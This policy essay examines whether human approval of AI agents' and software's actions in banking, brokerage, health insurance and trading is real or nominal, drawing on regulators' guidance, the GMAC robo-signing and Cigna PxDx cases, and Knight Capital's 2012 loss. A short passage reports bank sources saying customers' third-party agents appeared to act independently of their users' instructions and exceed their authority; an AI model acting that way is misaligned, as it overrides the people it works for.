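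The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the monitor needs both the authority and the "practical ability" to step in. A bank may choose the level of human involvement based on the potential consequences, the agent's autonomy, how reversible the action is, the volume of work, and other factors.

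High volume could be a reason for or against requiring human approval. An agent that sends 50,000 payments a day can do more damage than one that sends 50, but nobody can properly read 50,000 approval requests a day. The framework leaves this judgement to the bank and its examiner.

It also describes useful records. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document what the agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to review its work or suspend it. For example, a bank might record that its invoice agent can pay existing suppliers up to $5,000 but can't change bank details. An examiner could then compare the agent's log with its permitted actions, which is easier than judging whether a clerk thought carefully before approving an action.

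The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely because it shows what an examiner may ask. A compliance officer can copy its headings into a supplier questionnaire within a day, and a supplier that wants the bank's business will have to answer.

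The OCC says in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. A similar statement in a bank's files would, on its own, be poor evidence to an examiner that the review was careful.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether examiners will look for better evidence, because American law keeps bank examination reports confidential. There are no published figures on how often examiners test a bank's human reviewers or how many reviews they find were done in name only. By contrast, the PCAOB publishes how often auditors fail to gather enough evidence about managers' reviews.

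### What brokers' supervisor suggests

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for its member firms, which are American brokers. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It also warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that long chains of reasoning can make their results hard to trace.

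FINRA says firms exploring AI agents may wish to consider where to have a human in the loop and how to track agents' actions and decisions, monitor their access to systems and data, and restrict what they do. For generative AI more broadly, it mentions storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. By suggesting that firms consider "where" to have a human in the loop, FINRA implies that some actions can go ahead without one.

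The chapter creates no new duties, but the underlying rules are binding. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, and FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral. A firm that let an agent give customers unsuitable advice could therefore not defend itself by saying that no rule mentions agents.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert), a FINRA executive describes the types of agents that member firms have begun to explore. These agents write software, hold conversations, investigate possible fraud, monitor trading for market manipulation, or devise and carry out trading strategies. He reports "varying levels of human oversight" for several of these types but gives no figures on how many actions people approve.

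An older rule, FINRA's Rule 2210, generally requires a qualified supervisor at the firm to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is written material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If an agent drafts a newsletter for 5,000 customers, a supervisor has to approve it once. But if the agent writes a different email to each customer, the emails count as correspondence, and the firm may review them afterwards, choosing which ones to check according to risk. Advance approval is therefore required where one decision covers many readers, and a supervisor has time to read a newsletter properly.

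### Fines for missing messages

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep the communications they send and receive that relate to their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. If a broker's AI agent emails a customer about an order, the firm has to keep the email just as if an employee had written it.

The rule also protects records against tampering. A firm can store them in a form that nobody can alter or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, it can instead use a system with a complete time-stamped audit trail that shows every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. This trail can show that the email on file is the one the customer received, but not why the agent wrote it or whether anyone checked it first. To show that, a firm would need to store the prompts, actions and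 approvals, which FINRA suggests but doesn't require.

For years, many firms kept their email carefully while their staff, against company policy, did business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that the practice had been firm-wide and that managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the policies, had taken part. The firm paid the SEC $125 million. It had also answered subpoenas and other requests from SEC investigators without searching its employees' personal devices, so the investigators never received messages that might have been evidence in other cases.

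This was decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, and other firms had the same problem. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties totaling more than $1.1 billion against 16 of them, and by late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms.

The fines led some firms to buy software that captures text messages and some to punish their own staff. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had imposed penalties of a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million on individual employees. It is much harder to tell whether bankers stopped using their own phones. Nobody outside the firms can count messages that were never recorded, and continued enforcement doesn't prove that the habit persisted, because later cases can concern messages from years earlier.

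The fines support one part of the argument that legal duties sustain demand. Firms already had a duty to keep records, but many senior people ignored it until the SEC imposed large penalties. Firms then spent money on the record-keeping they lacked. A broker that paid $125 million over text messages will probably ask any supplier of AI agents how it stores the agent's messages.

The fines are weaker evidence that supervisors require human review, because the SEC imposed them for missing records. A firm that keeps every message an agent sends complies with Rule 17a-4 even if no employee reads them. An agent's log is more complete than an employee's memory, but it covers only the agents the firm knows about. A broker who pastes a client's question into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves the same kind of gap in the firm's records as one who uses WhatsApp.

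### Britain's doubts about a human in the loop

British officials have been more direct about the limits of approval. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in Sintra on 30 June that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She added that Britain's regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed.

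Consumers have so far mostly used agents to recommend purchases and then made the payment themselves, but technology companies, payment systems and merchants are working to automate the payment too. One of Breeden's examples is an agent told to refill the fridge. If it buys 30 items a week from four shops, asking for approval before each purchase would defeat its purpose. The customer could instead give consent once, for instance for groceries up to £120 a week. It would then be harder to prove what the customer agreed to, and to decide who pays if the agent orders too much, such as 40 litres of milk.

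In financial markets, she is concerned about how agents behave together. Many agents responding the same way to the same event could amplify a fall in prices, even if a person could defend each trade. She suggested exploring safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse. Electronic trading already has automatic limits and market-wide records.

Similar doubts had come up in February at the AI Consortium, a forum the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents and use them in markets as well as in the back office. One member expected errors to become so varied and hard to detect that firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time, not only its outputs. For some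 high-risk uses, members suggested circuit breakers, preset limits that halt a system when it crosses them.

Members also saw problems with these alternatives. Agents may act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers to stop them in time, and a kill switch that turns off one faulty system could block payments across the financial system. An approval step at least stops the agent at a point someone has chosen in advance.

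The minutes record the views of individual members, and neither regulator has adopted them as policy. Several members work for banks or for technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which stand to save or earn money if agents need fewer approvals. The central bank has no such interest, so Breeden's agreement on the main point carries more weight.

### Holding a manager responsible

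Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly on 10 June 2026. The board's recommendations have no legal force, but national supervisors often base their own rules on them.

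Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016, a bank must set out which senior manager is responsible for which part of its business. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

A failed migration at the British bank TSB shows how this might work with an AI supplier. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new system built by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank adequately managed and supervised the supplier, including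 getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

The same reasoning would apply to a manager who bought a payments agent and accepted the supplier's assurance that the agent's oversight features worked. Personal liability gives the manager a reason to ask what share of bad payments the reviewers catch, but also a reason to collect evidence of having been careful, and thousands of signed approvals look like that evidence. The regime therefore improves oversight only if regulators ask what the approvals achieved.

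### Fewer approvals, chosen more carefully

These positions probably reduce the number of human approvals a bank wants for its agents' actions, but they also make its requirements more precise. A bank that followed the OCC's factors would ask a supplier for approval steps it can set by amount, type of action and reversibility, because a single button for approving everything would not be enough. It would also want a way to stop the agent, a log that includes the model's version, and screens that show the reviewer relevant earlier events, such as a recent change of bank details.

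The earlier arithmetic helps explain why. Clicking through was the most profitable option there because the penalty depended only on having an approval step. Supervisors who look at consequences would penalise the harmful payments that get through. Suppose a bank's agent has the same figures as the invented invoice agent, with software that flags 100 of the 2,000 daily payments, including half of the harmful ones. The table shows how much each kind of review is worth to the bank per day for different total costs of an unstopped harmful payment, including the expected penalty.

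| Cost of each harmful payment missed | Read every payment | Read only flagged payments | Click through every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −$760 | $70 | −$47 |
| $100,000 | $200 | $550 | $33 |
| $200,000 | $1,400 | $1,150 | $133 |

Approving payments without reading them is never the best choice here, because it prevents too little harm. Carefully reviewing only flagged payments is best until missing a bad payment costs about $158,000, when reading every payment becomes worthwhile. Penalties based on results can therefore support careful review, and heavy penalties can even justify human approval of every action.

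This approach works only if harm comes to light and leads to a penalty. A bank may run an agent for years before a serious failure, and in the meantime it saves money by reviewing less. American supervisors have also promised not to criticise banks merely for departing from the model-risk guidance, and their framework for agents imposes no requirements. Neither text does much to stop a bank from cutting its review costs before something goes wrong.

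The demand for records looks more likely to last than the demand for human approval. Brokers have a specific duty to keep communications and have seen firms penalized for failing to do so. Records also become more important when nobody approves each action, since they may be the only way to find out what an agent did.

### The customer's agent at the bank's door

Banks also have to deal with agents they did not buy. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major American banks had detected third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password so it could act for them. Most banks' rules forbid this and require people to log in themselves.

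Morgan Stanley began blocking such agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) adds Wells Fargo to the banks that have restricted or blocked them. The accounts of what the agents did come mainly from unnamed people, some of whom told Mills that agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

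The banks' main difficulty is that they often can't tell whether a customer authorised an agent's actions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that had gained access on its own. If an agent logs in with a customer's password and transfers $3,000, the bank's log shows the customer making the transfer. The record is complete and time-stamped, but it lists the wrong actor and doesn't include what the customer had agreed to.

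Most banks have therefore allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent can look at balances and transactions, as budgeting apps already do, but can't move money. This is a much blunter control than an approval step. The banks adopted it to protect themselves and their customers, without waiting for a rule about agents. Still, several executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that banks need to find a middle ground.

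One possibility is a digital credential that identifies the agent, the person who authorised it and the limits of its authority. A bank could then check that a $3,000 transfer was within the customer's $5,000 limit and let it through without asking anyone. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards and is working on such credentials with other standards bodies. He told Daly that until the credentials exist, banks are right to limit or block agents.

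Credentials would not show whether the agent had used its authority sensibly. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, told Daly that auditors have traditionally tested individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. With agents, he said, they also have to test the whole sequence of actions, including unexpected ones. He wants companies to reassess their controls when they update the model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or give the agent a broader mandate.

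For now, these restrictions can keep a human step that the customer wanted to remove. If the manufacturer's bank applied them to business accounts, the manufacturer's invoice agent could read the balance and prepare the day's payments, but an employee would still have to log in and send them.

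## Signatures given in seconds: mortgage affidavits and health insurance denials

An employee who has to send each payment by hand may still send it without reading it. In two American cases, the rules required a person's judgement, but the volume of work led people to sign without exercising it. GMAC Mortgage had an employee swear to the facts of thousands of foreclosures without checking them. At the health insurer Cigna, doctors rejected claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to internal documents. Both practices lasted for years, and figures on volume and speed helped to expose them.

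### What the signer at GMAC swore to

In 23 American states, lenders usually go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. If no important fact is in dispute, the lender can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. An affidavit, or sworn written statement, then replaces a witness, and the person who signs it must know the facts personally. If the homeowner doesn't respond, the affidavit is the judge's only evidence.

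Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC, one of the largest mortgage servicers. Servicers collect payments and handle foreclosures for a loan's owner. Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer representing a Maine homeowner for free, questioned Stephan under oath on 7 June 2010. In her case, Stephan had sworn that he had custody and control of the loan's records and that the attached loan documents were true copies.

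In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (Maine District Court, 2010), Stephan explained how his department handled affidavits. Outside lawyers drafted each one and supplied the figures. His team printed it, filled in the blanks and stamped his name on it without verifying the contents. Stephan compared the figures with GMAC's computer system, signed the affidavit and handed it back for a notary to certify. In *Foreclosed Justice*, Cox (2010) told Congress that Stephan did not look at the attached documents and that notaries falsely certified that he had sworn the statement in front of them.

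Mainebiz's *Finding a door* reports that Stephan did check the balance and the due date. But he did not know how other departments entered payments or how GMAC ensured the data were accurate. This check could catch a typing error in the affidavit, but not a payment GMAC had credited to the wrong loan.

He estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, including deeds and mortgage transfers as well as affidavits. He accepted that the figure may have been 10,000 the previous December. At 400 documents in an eight-hour day, he would have had an average of 72 seconds for each. That is longer than the 30 seconds an attentive reviewer took in the invented invoice example, but far too short to find the original loan documents and trace the borrower's payments.

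### How the affidavits came to light

Four years earlier, in 2006, a Florida judge had found that GMAC submitted false testimony, penalised the company and ordered it to prove that it had changed its practices. In response, GMAC filed a policy directive from its legal staff. According to Cox, the company never followed the directive, and the witness from the Florida case later became Stephan's supervisor.

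Stephan also described his work under oath in another Florida case in December 2009, but that testimony had little public effect. The Maine transcript spread because Cox posted it to an email list for consumer lawyers (Mother Jones, 2010), and a Florida lawyer's blog then published it. GMAC asked the Maine court to stop Cox from sharing it and to penalise him. The court refused and penalised GMAC for bad faith.

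By then GMAC had halted foreclosures in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal. Pew Charitable Trusts (2010) reports that some of the biggest banks announced their own freezes and that every state attorney general began investigating. Employees of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had also testified about their signing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. The practice became known as robo-signing.

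The servicers had taken little risk. Cox estimated that judges refused more than 75% of the servicers' requests for summary judgment in cases that his volunteers and a legal aid group handled. But fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it. If 6 in 100 homeowners had a lawyer, and a servicer lost three-quarters of those cases but won all the others, it would lose fewer than 5 cases in 100.

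The servicers described the false statements as technical defects. The head of mortgage operations at GMAC's parent company told Congress that the company had found no foreclosure on a borrower who wasn't in default. Cox responded by citing a newspaper report that GMAC had started foreclosure three times on an Ohio mortgage that was not in default, but he acknowledged that he had no statistics on wrongful foreclosures. Without them, nobody can say what share of wrongful foreclosures careful signers would have prevented. Careful signers would have confirmed most of the affidavits.

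### The settlement of 2012

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a settlement worth about $25 billion with the five largest servicers, including GMAC's parent, Ally Financial. Most of the money went to reducing and refinancing borrowers' loans. People who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011 received about $1.5 billion, or roughly $1,480 each.

The servicing standards in the settlement addressed the causes of nominal review more directly than most laws on human oversight do. Signers had to review the relevant records and have personal knowledge of what they swore to. Servicers had to employ enough people to give signers reasonable time, and could not pay staff or contractors by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

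Each servicer also had to set up an internal group, separate from the foreclosure staff, to test samples of its files every quarter. An independent monitor checked that group's work. If more than 5% of the sampled affidavits failed, the servicer had to correct the problem. A court could fine it up to $1 million if it didn't, or up to $5 million for some repeated failures. Unlike the manufacturer's payment policy, the settlement set a numerical standard for the review itself and had an outsider check whether servicers met it.

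These arrangements lasted only three and a half years. The older rule that a signer must have personal knowledge still applies, but it also applied when Stephan was signing 400 documents a day.

In October 2010, New York's courts began requiring the lender's lawyer to confirm in writing that the lawyer had taken reasonable steps to verify the foreclosure papers. New foreclosure filings there then fell sharply. The drop suggests that many lawyers were not ready to vouch for their clients' documents, but it doesn't show how many earlier filings were wrong, since servicers were also pausing cases elsewhere.

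### How Cigna's doctors rejected claims

Health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to review such refusals. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had met that requirement for more than ten years with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

Cigna drew up a list that paired certain tests and procedures with the illnesses for which it considered them necessary. Software checked the procedure and illness codes on each claim against this list. Cigna automatically paid the claims that matched. It grouped the others for a company doctor, who rejected them with an electronic signature without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said rejecting 50 claims took 10 seconds.

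Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have spent 25,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, or about 3,000 per working day.

An internal presentation from 2014 shows why Cigna did not pay for real review. The company had been paying every claim for a nerve test without review, and was considering adding the test to the list. It expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejection. Former executives said that an ordinary rejection, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If real review had cost $200, Cigna would have lost $65 on each rejection instead of saving $135. Paying such claims or rejecting them unread both made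 more financial sense, and Cigna added the test to the list.

Cigna Healthcare replied that the story was full of errors. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 cheap tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that doctors review the rest. The check happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. Providers can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a rejected service.

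Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the remaining 6% amounted to 300,000 claims in two months, the software would have checked about 5 million. Cigna also reasonably argues that matching codes handles small claims cheaply and consistently, and it compares PxDx with Medicare, the public insurance programme. But ProPublica notes that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims and does not reject any on medical grounds. Cigna put a doctor's name on a medical judgement that, according to the executive who designed PxDx, no doctor or nurse had made.

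A rule of this kind can also produce errors that someone reading the file would notice. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected the claim. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. An outside reviewer read the record and overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

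### The lawsuits over PxDx

Within months, California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other states, and the chair of a House committee had written to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide claims, because doctors used the software to reject them. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading. The judge held that the wording of the insurance plans does not let software make the decision while a doctor merely "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot even oversee the software.

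At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. He also dismissed much of the case. Three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna submitted evidence that the system had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence that it had. Like the Uber drivers, they needed the company's records to show how it had made the decision. Courthouse News reports that some patients could also continue with claims under California's unfair competition law.

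In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, proposes further exchanges of evidence into spring 2027, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a separate suit over software UnitedHealth used has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

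### State laws that require a clinician

Cigna's system operated under a California rule that allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, which the state passed in 2024, also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that simple code matching is not an algorithm.

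Other states followed. NFP, an insurance broker, attributes interest in such laws partly to a US Senate committee report, which found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. Some of the laws make it harder than others to satisfy the requirement with a signature.

| Law | In force since | Rule for denials | What helps regulators check |
|---|---|---|---|
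| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A clinician decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances | The software must be open to inspection |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner may audit its use at any time |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not replace the clinician's role | Insurers report whether they used AI in denials |
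| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis | Insurers must disclose their use of AI |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement | No special reporting on reviews |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an insurer can argue that a doctor's click provides a second basis for the denial. Texas has the strictest wording, though an insurer could still dispute whether software that only sorts claims has partly made the decision. Arizona's rule most directly targets signing in batches. California's rule could be the easiest to enforce with a log, which could show that a doctor never opened a file and so cannot have considered the medical history in it.

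None of the five laws sets a minimum time per denial, limits how many a doctor may sign in a day, or requires insurers to record which documents the doctor opened. It is too early to judge their enforcement, particularly in Arizona, where the law has applied for only five months. The laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans with employer insurance are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

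### How volume empties a signature

Both companies sent reviewers work regardless of how much they could read. GMAC's lawyers sent Stephan's department about 400 requests a day, and Cigna's software passed on every claim with mismatched codes. There is no evidence that either company set an hourly target. But Cox says that servicers paid bonuses to the law firms that foreclosed fastest, and Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow on the scorecard, even if her decisions were better.

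The companies then had people make decisions without the material they needed in front of them. Stephan received folders of affidavits, sometimes without the legal complaint attached. Cigna's doctors received groups of claims that had already failed the software's test. To open a file, they would have had to interrupt the batch, and nothing on the screen or in the folder gave them a particular reason to choose one case over another.

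Wrong approvals rarely had consequences for the person who signed. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx rejection, close to Cox's figure of 6% for homeowners who could get legal help. Even when patients appealed, a different doctor could handle the case, as happened to van Terheyden. The first doctor might never learn of the mistake, but she would have had to do extra work right away to avoid it.

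None of this showed in the finished documents. A judge who received one of Stephan's affidavits saw the same signature and notary's stamp as on a carefully checked one, and Cigna's patients saw a doctor's name. A judge had little reason to check the work behind a signature when a foreclosure was uncontested, whereas auditors of company accounts have to do so.

A single denial letter looks plausible, so the problem was visible only in totals, such as one doctor's 121,000 rejections in two months. The Cigna figures came from the scorecards, which managers kept to track output and reporters later saw. The evidence at GMAC was less direct, because the monthly total was Stephan's own estimate under oath. He kept no log of what he signed, although the department's notaries logged what they notarised.

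An AI agent's audit trail would make the same count much easier. If the manufacturer's recruiter selected all 900 rejections and approved them together, the log would show 900 approvals at the same second. But the manufacturer controls the log. If it expected the times to be used against it, it could record the approvals without them, or have the software keep each application on the screen for 30 seconds whether or not she read it. Outsiders may also need a leak or a court order to see the log. The patients suing Cigna began with figures from a news story, and the company has since had to give them nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

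## Electronic trading: order limits and records after human approval ended

Cigna kept a doctor's signature on every rejection, although its doctors did not open the files. In share trading, people stopped handling most orders as software took over in the 2000s. American and European regulators required automatic limits on orders, software tests, ways to stop the software, and detailed records, rather than trying to bring people back. Those rules are still in force. However, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had no limits where it needed them, and the SEC has cut the budget of the main American record of orders since 2025.

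### How software displaced the people who handled orders

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a trader called a specialist used to match buyers and sellers of each listed share. In January 2005 the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to fill a small order at the market price, according to 2010 SEC figures. Electronic rivals were much faster. By October 2009 the exchange had automated too and took 0.7 seconds, but its share of trading in its own listed companies had fallen from 79% to 25%. The SEC cited estimates that high-frequency traders, whose software sends and cancels orders in fractions of a second, accounted for at least half of American share trading.

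The Paris stock exchange began moving to an electronic order book in 1986, and the London Stock Exchange followed for its largest companies in 1997. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, studied trading in nine countries in May 2013. It attributed 24% of the value traded to high-frequency firms on a narrow definition and 43% on a broader one.

American regulation sped up the change. Rules the SEC adopted in 2005 generally bar a market from filling an order at a worse price than another market is displaying, but they protect only prices that are available immediately and automatically. A market that made orders wait for a person could therefore lose business even when it offered the best price.

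Speed also matters to the firms that trade. Suppose a dealer offers to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02, earning two cents on each pair of trades. News then raises the share's value to $20.10. Software can change the dealer's prices in under a millisecond, but an employee who has to approve the change might need two seconds. In that time, faster traders buy at $20.02, and the dealer loses eight cents a share, the profit on four ordinary pairs of trades. When a lower price would attract customers, the dealer loses them to faster competitors.

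The volume of quotes alone would now make individual approval impossible. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports a median of 243.8 billion price quotes a day for American listed options by March 2025, up from 8.8 billion in January 2017. That is more than 10 million a second over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. A person approving one every second could approve 23,400 a day. People still handle some orders, but the SEC describes the vast majority of transactions as electronic.

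Kulveit and colleagues had no example of an organisation that kept people in charge and lost out to competitors. The New York Stock Exchange comes close, although its rivals also competed on fees and benefited from the 2005 rules.

### What regulators required instead of approval

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the rule's main requirements. Brokers need automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the whole firm. Other controls must block orders that fall outside set price or size limits or look like duplicates.

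Suppose a broker limits a customer to $5 million per order and $50 million in total. If someone types 1,000,000 shares instead of 10,000 at $20 each, the broker's software rejects the $20 million order before it reaches the exchange. If faulty software sends 200 orders of $400,000 in a second, each order passes the first limit, but the total limit blocks everything after the 125th. A person approving the orders one by one could easily miss that pattern. An examiner can check either limit by submitting orders that exceed it in a test system and seeing whether the broker's software blocks them.

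The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule, so a person still signs off on the system of controls, though not on individual orders.

The EU's law on financial markets, MiFID II, has regulated algorithmic trading in more detail since January 2018. Firms must test their algorithms before using them, monitor trading in real time, and have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. They must also limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. High-frequency firms must keep time-sequenced records of every order, including cancelled ones. Firms' reports of completed trades identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision.

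The EU rules keep human approval for exceptions, which are rare enough for someone to examine properly. After an algorithm repeats a strategy a set number of times, the firm's system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, the risk-management staff must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it.

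### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other markets. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

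In late July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

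From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally did not read them, and the fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which, without its counter, kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of shares.

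Senior staff saw a huge position building in an internal account soon after the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate an automatic stop at the limit would have halted the router within a second. Knight relied on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

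Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, and those servers then activated Power Peg too.

Knight had controls against bad orders, but most of them came before the router. The 212 customer orders were valid, and the error arose after those checks. The router had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these had. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. If the manufacturer's invoice agent paid an invoice 50 times, a clerk who had approved the invoice at the start would not catch the error, but comparing the money leaving the bank account with the invoices due that day could.

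One human check would probably have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server. If the check took a technician an hour at $60, it would have been worth doing even with a one-in-seven-million chance of preventing the loss. Having people approve software changes can therefore still be valuable where they can no longer approve each action.

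Knight's formal reviews caught none of this. Knight assessed its compliance with the market access rule mostly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router failed. Employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed. After a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by using test data in live trading, Knight changed only the controls related to that mistake.

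Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012 without noticing that it stated Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had already signed a supporting report with a similar error, though all eight believed that Knight was in compliance. Signing once a year left plenty of time for a careful review, but the nine signers did not carry one out.

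Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so a broker that studied the case had far more reason to fear such a loss than the penalty. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to reconsider their controls and the wording of their certifications.

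### A record of every order

Limits can stop a bad order, but regulators need records to find out who sent it and why prices moved. Before 2012, regulators had to combine data from several incomplete systems, which was slow and prone to error. That year, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database covering American shares and listed options. The exchanges and FINRA did not report it fully implemented until July 2024.

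The CAT records when a broker receives or creates an order, where the order goes, and whether anyone changes, cancels or fills it. Software links these events into one history, even when the order passes through several firms. An older reporting system records only completed trades, so it cannot reveal spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they are filled.

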